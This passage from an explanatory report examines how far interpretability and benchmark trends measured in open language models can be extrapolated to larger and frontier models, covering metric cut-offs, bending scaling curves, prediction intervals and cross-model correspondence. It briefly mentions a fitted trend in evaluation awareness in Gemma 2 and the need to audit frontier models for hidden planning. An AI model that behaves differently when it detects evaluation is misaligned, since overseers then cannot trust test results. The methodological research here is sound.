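and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p^L, if errors on different tokens are independent. In the example below, the error per token halves with every tenfold increase in size and the answer has ten tokens.

| Parameters | Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
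| 1 billion | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

As models get larger, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero up to a billion parameters and then rises steeply. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model will almost certainly get no answer fully right, which looks like a complete lack of the ability.

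Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on arithmetic with four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. As the models grew, accuracy on longer answers jumped, but the number of edits needed to correct an answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, occurred with just two metrics, both of which give either full marks or none.

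Measurements of mechanisms also have cut-offs. Paulo and Belrose, for example, counted a feature as shared at a similarity of 0.7. If a typical similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.69 and then 0.72 across three model sizes, the number of shared features could jump at the last step. Plotting the similarities would show whether they jumped too.

Some jumps in performance remain even with a better metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss, the average prediction error on training text, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On four of 12 tests, including school and university exam questions and maths problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the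 loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained on the two exam tests when they used continuous metrics, such as the probability given to the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues offer a different reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. Their two clusters of models remained visible when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and loss sometimes revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden. So models may really divide into those that have learned a method and those that haven't, even though the chance of learning it changes gradually with size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

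A jump between two neighbouring sizes in a series has at least three possible causes: a cut-off in the metric, the luck of one training run, or a real threshold. Using a continuous metric helps rule out the cut-off, and training each size with more seeds helps rule out luck. A jump that remains after both checks is good evidence of a threshold.

### Curves that bend

Smooth trends can also change direction. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that tried to predict scores from pre-training loss. Only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

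The trend on a given test could also depend on details of the study. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two research groups had both used and found different trends on three. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different format and number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in only one study because the other study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Several models close together in size can therefore be less informative than a few that are far apart.

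These results concern test scores, and mechanisms might change with model size more or less regularly than scores do. But the results make it hard to assume that a mechanism measured at four or five sizes follows a straight line. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check for a predictable trend in each new setting before relying on one.

Comparing models by loss instead of size removes some of the irregularity. A 2-billion-parameter model that trained for a long time may be closer to a briefly trained 7-billion model than their sizes suggest, and the loss reflects this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that performance follows loss across changes in scale, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the training data stay the same. Pythia meets this condition, but Qwen and Gemma models can't be put on one curve because their developers used different data. The paper also reports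 that, even with fixed data, well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in test scores but don't eliminate it.

### How to make a series more convincing

More models would narrow the prediction interval. Suppose that a straight line is the right curve for Qwen2.5 and that all the scatter comes from random variation between training runs. With 12 sizes spread evenly over the same range instead of the existing six, the interval at a trillion parameters would shrink from ±0.25 to about ±0.17. With ten seeds at each of the existing sizes, it would shrink to about ±0.11. It can't get much narrower than that, because the trillion-parameter model would itself be a single run, subject to the same random variation.

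Repeated seeds can also reveal that a fitted curve has the wrong shape. If the runs at each size differ from one another by about 0.01, but the average at one size lies 0.05 from the curve, the curve is probably wrong. With one run per size, researchers can't tell whether a gap like that comes from luck or from the curve. Repeating runs of large models is too expensive, but researchers could repeat the small ones and use their variation as a rough guide to the rest. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest some caution here, since the variation between seeds can itself change with size.

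It also helps to choose the curve, the metric, the layer and the rule for excluding models before seeing the results. A researcher who expects a signal to fade should say in advance that its AUROC will level off at 0.5. One who tries a line, a power law and an S-shaped curve and then keeps the best fit has used some of the evidence to choose the curve, and the usual interval doesn't account for that.

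The most direct check is to predict the largest model's result from the smaller models' results before measuring it. Manek's scores show one way such a test can turn out.

| Models used for the line | Model predicted | Prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 3 billion | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.746 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion | Gemma 2 27B | 0.590 | 0.586 |

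The line's prediction for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model passed the test, with an error of only 0.016. But the prediction interval ran from 0.50 to 0.99, so almost any result would have counted as a success. Guessing the average of the five smaller models would have given 0.748, which is nearly as accurate. A useful test needs an interval narrow enough that the prediction could fail, and the prediction should beat a simple guess such as "no change".

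Gemma 2 passes with an even smaller error, 0.004, but its line also predicts a score of 0.35 at a trillion parameters. Going from 27 billion parameters to a trillion is a 37-fold increase, compared with a threefold increase from 9 to 27 billion. An accurate prediction over the smaller increase doesn't guarantee one over the larger, during which the score would reach its floor.

These examples are also easier than a real forecast, because all the scores were already public. Guide Labs came closer to a real forecast with its predictions for its 8-billion-parameter model. An independent group could do something similar with Gemma 3 by measuring a new feature in the four smaller models, publishing the curve and the interval, and only then measuring the feature in the 27-billion-parameter model. With four models the multiplier t is still 4.3, so the interval will often be too wide for the forecast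 to fail. It would be better for the researchers to also state a narrower range in advance and count the forecast as wrong if the result falls outside it.

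## How far beyond the largest open model can a trend reach?

How far a trend can be extended depends on the kind of claim. If a simple and useful mechanism appears in open models of every size, a much larger model probably has it too. A trend is weaker evidence that the larger model uses the same algorithm, and it supports numerical forecasts only for models slightly larger than those in the series. It is almost no evidence that a larger model lacks a mechanism.

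Published feature circuits in open models stop at 14 billion parameters, so researchers usually extrapolate from models far smaller than Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model. Some proprietary models may also be smaller than Kimi K3, so the gap is not simply between open and closed models.

### The case for extrapolating

Nearly all language models first learn to predict the next token, and much of their training text comes from the same public web. A method that reduces prediction error in a small model should therefore also be useful in a large one. Some methods do recur across sizes, including the steps of the John-and-Mary circuit and the marks that Llama and Qwen models use to track characters' beliefs.

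Hanna and Ameisen noted that two-step reasoning circuits in Gemma 2 2B resemble those in Claude, which extends the evidence to a proprietary model, but they mentioned the resemblance in a single sentence and did not measure it. A stronger test would make the same change in both models, such as replacing the features for Texas with those for California, and compare how often each model's answer changes to match.

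The evidence about training data is more systematic. Developers often try a change in data on small models first, which works only if large models respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with models of 40 to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets and measured each model's loss on six sets of test text. For each test set, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest one.

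The results usually agreed closely, even for a 57-million-parameter model trained with 175 times less compute than the largest. For a 40-million-parameter model trained with 370 times less compute, agreement was noticeably weaker on two of the six test sets, both question-answering tests. On some tasks, the small models' losses were informative even though their answers were no better than guesses.

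This supports extrapolation only indirectly, because two models can respond alike to a change in data while processing text differently. Each correlation also rests on ten datasets, and the largest model is small by current standards. In a more practical test, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to choose training data for the largest one. The benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, although losses were still correlated across a 175-fold gap.

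Agreement may also be weaker for individual training passages, since Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages differed between small and large models. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the whole training set, which probably averages out such differences.

### The case against

A larger model may replace a mechanism instead of strengthening it. For instance, induction scores barely change when function-vector heads take over from induction heads in learning from examples, so a trend in those scores would not reveal the replacement. Another replacement could occur between the largest model researchers have analysed and a frontier model.

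Frontier models also differ from open base models in how they are trained. If reinforcement learning encourages planning, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest, a series of base models can't show how much a heavily post-trained frontier model plans.

Some researchers also say that small-model findings often fail on large models. In a 2026 forum discussion about whether models have coherent personas, a participant called Spies suspected that clean, interpretable structure is more common in larger models. Spies named three methods that seem to work much better on models like Claude than on open models with 27 or 70 billion parameters. Another participant replied that very many small-model results fail to generalise, which limits their use for understanding frontier models. Neither participant cited a direct comparison for these opinions, which published tests of the three methods support only in part.

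The first method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from an Anthropic paper on what the company calls a global workspace. For each word in the vocabulary, it estimates which small change in a layer's activations would make the model more likely to output that word, next or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts gives one direction per word. Researchers can use these directions to look for concepts the model is using but has not written.

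*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, repeated many of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The core findings held, but some were weaker or less clean than in the original. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate fact had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the test did not show that Qwen relies on the intermediate fact.

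The review suggests that the failures may be due to experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities. Qwen and Claude also come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The same team briefly tried the J-lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and got reasonable results, but did not check them carefully.

The second method, natural language autoencoders, describes activations in words. A forum post, *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, reports using it with the J-lens on Llama 3.3 70B. The post splits the direction for each of various concepts into a part that the J-lens can detect and a part that it can't, then adds each part to the model's activations. Llama named the concept 80 per cent of the time when the first part was added and never when the second was, but the autoencoder could read both. Both methods therefore seem to work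 at 70 billion parameters, but a result from one model can't show whether they work better on larger ones.

The third method does have a published test across sizes. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They trained one small add-on, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own quirk, and tested it on copies with quirks not used in its training. In Qwen3, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10 per cent at every size.

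This fits the view that the method works better on larger models, but it does not show that their internal structure is cleaner. The adapter has to learn a task, and larger models usually learn tasks better. The main experiments also used Llama 3.3 70B instead of Claude, so they don't support the contrast Spies drew between the two.

### Where does a closed model belong on the axis?

To extend a trend to a frontier model, researchers have to place that model on the horizontal axis. The usual axis is the number of parameters, which most companies do not disclose for their proprietary models. For a mixture-of-experts model, even a published size is ambiguous. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model uses 17 billion parameters at a time, and on a logarithmic axis these figures are

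log₁₀(397 / 17) = 1.37

tenfold steps apart. If a score rises by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in size, the prediction for this model differs by 0.14 depending on which figure the researchers choose.

Training compute takes account of the amount of training as well as size. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

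But ranking models by training compute can put a small model above a much larger one. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²² operations. Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³. The Qwen model ranks higher because it used about six times the compute, although it has a twentieth of the parameters and fewer layers. That ranking would be misleading for a mechanism that needs many layers. These estimates also leave out the compute that went into a teacher model, and companies often keep their training compute secret.

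Loss is comparable only between models trained on the same data, and Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss can change its apparent relationship with test performance.

Benchmark scores are the easiest substitute to obtain for a closed model, because anyone who can query the model can test it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used them because most open families have only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions. The paper collected scores on standard tests for 77 base models from 21 families. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a few underlying abilities could summarise the scores. The first, a general ability, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent.

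Within each family, general ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν,

where S is ability, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. Some families get more ability from the same compute, but all of them can share one ability axis. Ruan and colleagues label this axis with the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same ability.

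Suppose a Llama 2 model trained with 10²² operations has an ability score of 60, and each tenfold increase in training operations adds 10 points. A closed model that scores 90 is then treated as equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁵ operations, whatever its actual size.

The method predicted test scores well. In the standard setup, the researchers fitted curves to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 models with more. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, the method was much more accurate than predictions based on compute. The researchers published their formulas in advance, and the predictions remained accurate when checked about four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

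However, Ruan and colleagues predicted test scores from other test scores, and internal mechanisms may not follow the same axis. Hu and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence, finding that similarity between models' representations tracked MMLU scores better than parameter count. But two models with equal scores may have been trained differently and use different mechanisms.

Benchmark scores can also change meaning over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on test-like tasks makes performance look more predictable but also makes scores depend partly on when a model was made. A recent model may therefore outscore an older one with the same underlying ability. Scores also stop showing which models are more capable once all the models answer nearly every question correctly.

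Researchers could test whether a mechanism follows ability more closely than size by measuring it in a dozen open models from several families. A dozen may be enough, because Ruan and colleagues kept most of their accuracy with 12 well-chosen models instead of 47.

### What would have to match?

Researchers also have to specify what they expect to find in the larger model. An attention head's number in one model doesn't identify the corresponding head in another, so the claim has to be broader than a prediction about a particular head number. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott likens his five kinds of correspondence to the ways neuroscientists compare cells in different brains.

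The table applies the five kinds to induction heads, using the research that Trott reviews.

| Correspondence | What to expect in another model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads that continue repeated sequences | Present in models of various sizes |
| Development | Heads that form at a similar point in training | Similar across models |
| Position | Heads at a similar relative depth | Broadly similar |
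| Relations | Previous-token heads that supply the induction heads with information | Present, partly by definition |
| Configuration | Heads that occupy a similar region of the model's weights | Trott knows of no study |

Another reason Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation is that they work directly on tokens, not on a category humans devised, and detecting repetition helps with the task every language model trains on. The case for generalisation would be weaker for a mechanism that handles a specialised human concept.

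In Trott's own experiment, previous-token heads began to form at around step 1,000, or after about 2 billion tokens, in Pythia models of every size he tested. Their development over training correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The correlation was higher when both models were larger, which would support extrapolation if that pattern continued. But curves of this shape correlate strongly in any case, and the largest model he tested has only 410 million parameters. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the output.

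Induction heads meet four of the framework's five criteria, so a frontier model very probably has them. But meeting those criteria doesn't show that a frontier model relies on induction heads to learn from examples. Outsiders also can't check most of the criteria in a closed model, because that requires its activations, its weights or saved versions from its training.

One objection is that automated tools may soon map the circuits of each new model, which would make extrapolation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble one another. Outsiders would also still need to extrapolate, because they would lack access to closed models.

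### Same answers, different reasons?

Outsiders can test some closed models by changing the prompt. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each question, they calculated

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

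which shows how strongly the model favours "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent and "no" 20 per cent, ℓ is 1.4. If deleting a sentence makes the answers equally likely, ℓ falls to zero, so that sentence contributed 1.4.

The table shows the median agreement between two models, measured as the share of variation in one model's figures that the other's can explain.

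| Questions | Agreement on the answer | Agreement on each sentence's influence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

When all the questions are pooled, models often seem to agree on an answer for different reasons. This pattern arises mostly because any two models that are usually right will favour "yes" on one group of questions and "no" on the other, which raises their agreement on answers. Holding the correct answer fixed removes most of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons, and the gap reverses when both models are right. Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal cautiously because it comes from a selected subset of questions.

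Even so, agreement about what influences the answer is limited. It was 0.45 for sentences, although repeated measurements showed that random variation would still allow at least 0.91. For single words, agreement fell to 0.17.

The researchers could also look at the activations in five open models. Deleting a sentence moved the final activations by similar amounts in different models, with a median agreement of 0.84. Agreement was only 0.20 on how closely the movement aligned with the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Attention patterns matched at about 0.90, yet they explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in sentence influence. Similar attention patterns across a size series are therefore weak evidence that the models use the same mechanism.

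Two models from the same family did not always agree more than two from different families. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o agreed on answers at 0.85, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models agreed with each other at 0.80. How well an open model substitutes for a frontier model can also depend on the prompt. When one sentence in the passage strongly supported the answer, Qwen2.5 14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent by chance. On the remaining prompts, it did so in 47 per cent of cases.

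These tests can rule out some poor substitutes, but they do not reveal a closed model's circuits, because two models may depend on the same sentence and process it differently. The researchers also had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, which do not provide the token probabilities the method needs.

### Four kinds of claim

The table compares how far different claims can be extrapolated beyond the models researchers have measured. The distances are rough judgements because no study has established general limits.

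| Claim about a larger model | Example | Reasonable reach |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | It has induction heads | Tenfold or more, if the mechanism is simple and common |
| The algorithm is the same | It tracks beliefs by marking characters and objects | About tenfold, if several families share the algorithm |
| A quantity has a given value | A probe reaches an AUROC of 0.8 | About threefold, within one family |
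| A mechanism is absent | It does not plan a rhyme in advance | Little or none |

Claims that a mechanism exists reach furthest because they allow the details to differ. A larger model can have the mechanism in other layers, use more attention heads for it, or combine it with something else. This also makes the claims less informative, since a mechanism can be present without having much effect.

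Claims about algorithms predict more and can fail in more ways. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as the largest model in which Prakash and colleagues found their belief-tracking algorithm, so it is reasonable to expect Kimi K3 to use the same algorithm on similar stories. Researchers with enough hardware could check, because the model is open. Extrapolation is less promising for rhyme planning, because open models already seem to differ in how they plan rhymes.

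To predict a quantity in a frontier model, researchers need the right curve and the model's size or compute. The line fitted to evaluation awareness in Gemma 2 worked for a threefold increase in size but gave an absurd result at a trillion parameters. Predicting from one family to another is riskier still, since the largest activations, for example, differ widely between families. If a company discloses neither size nor compute, outsiders can at most predict whether a quantity will be higher or lower than in the open models.

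Claims that a mechanism is absent are the hardest to extend to larger models, because they have to rule out every form the mechanism could take, while one successful experiment can show that a mechanism exists. For example, researchers could not have inferred from Qwen3's rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its lines in advance. Hanna and Ameisen therefore limit their conclusion to the models they tested and recommend monitoring planning as models grow. To rule out hidden planning in a frontier model, an auditor would need to examine that model directly.
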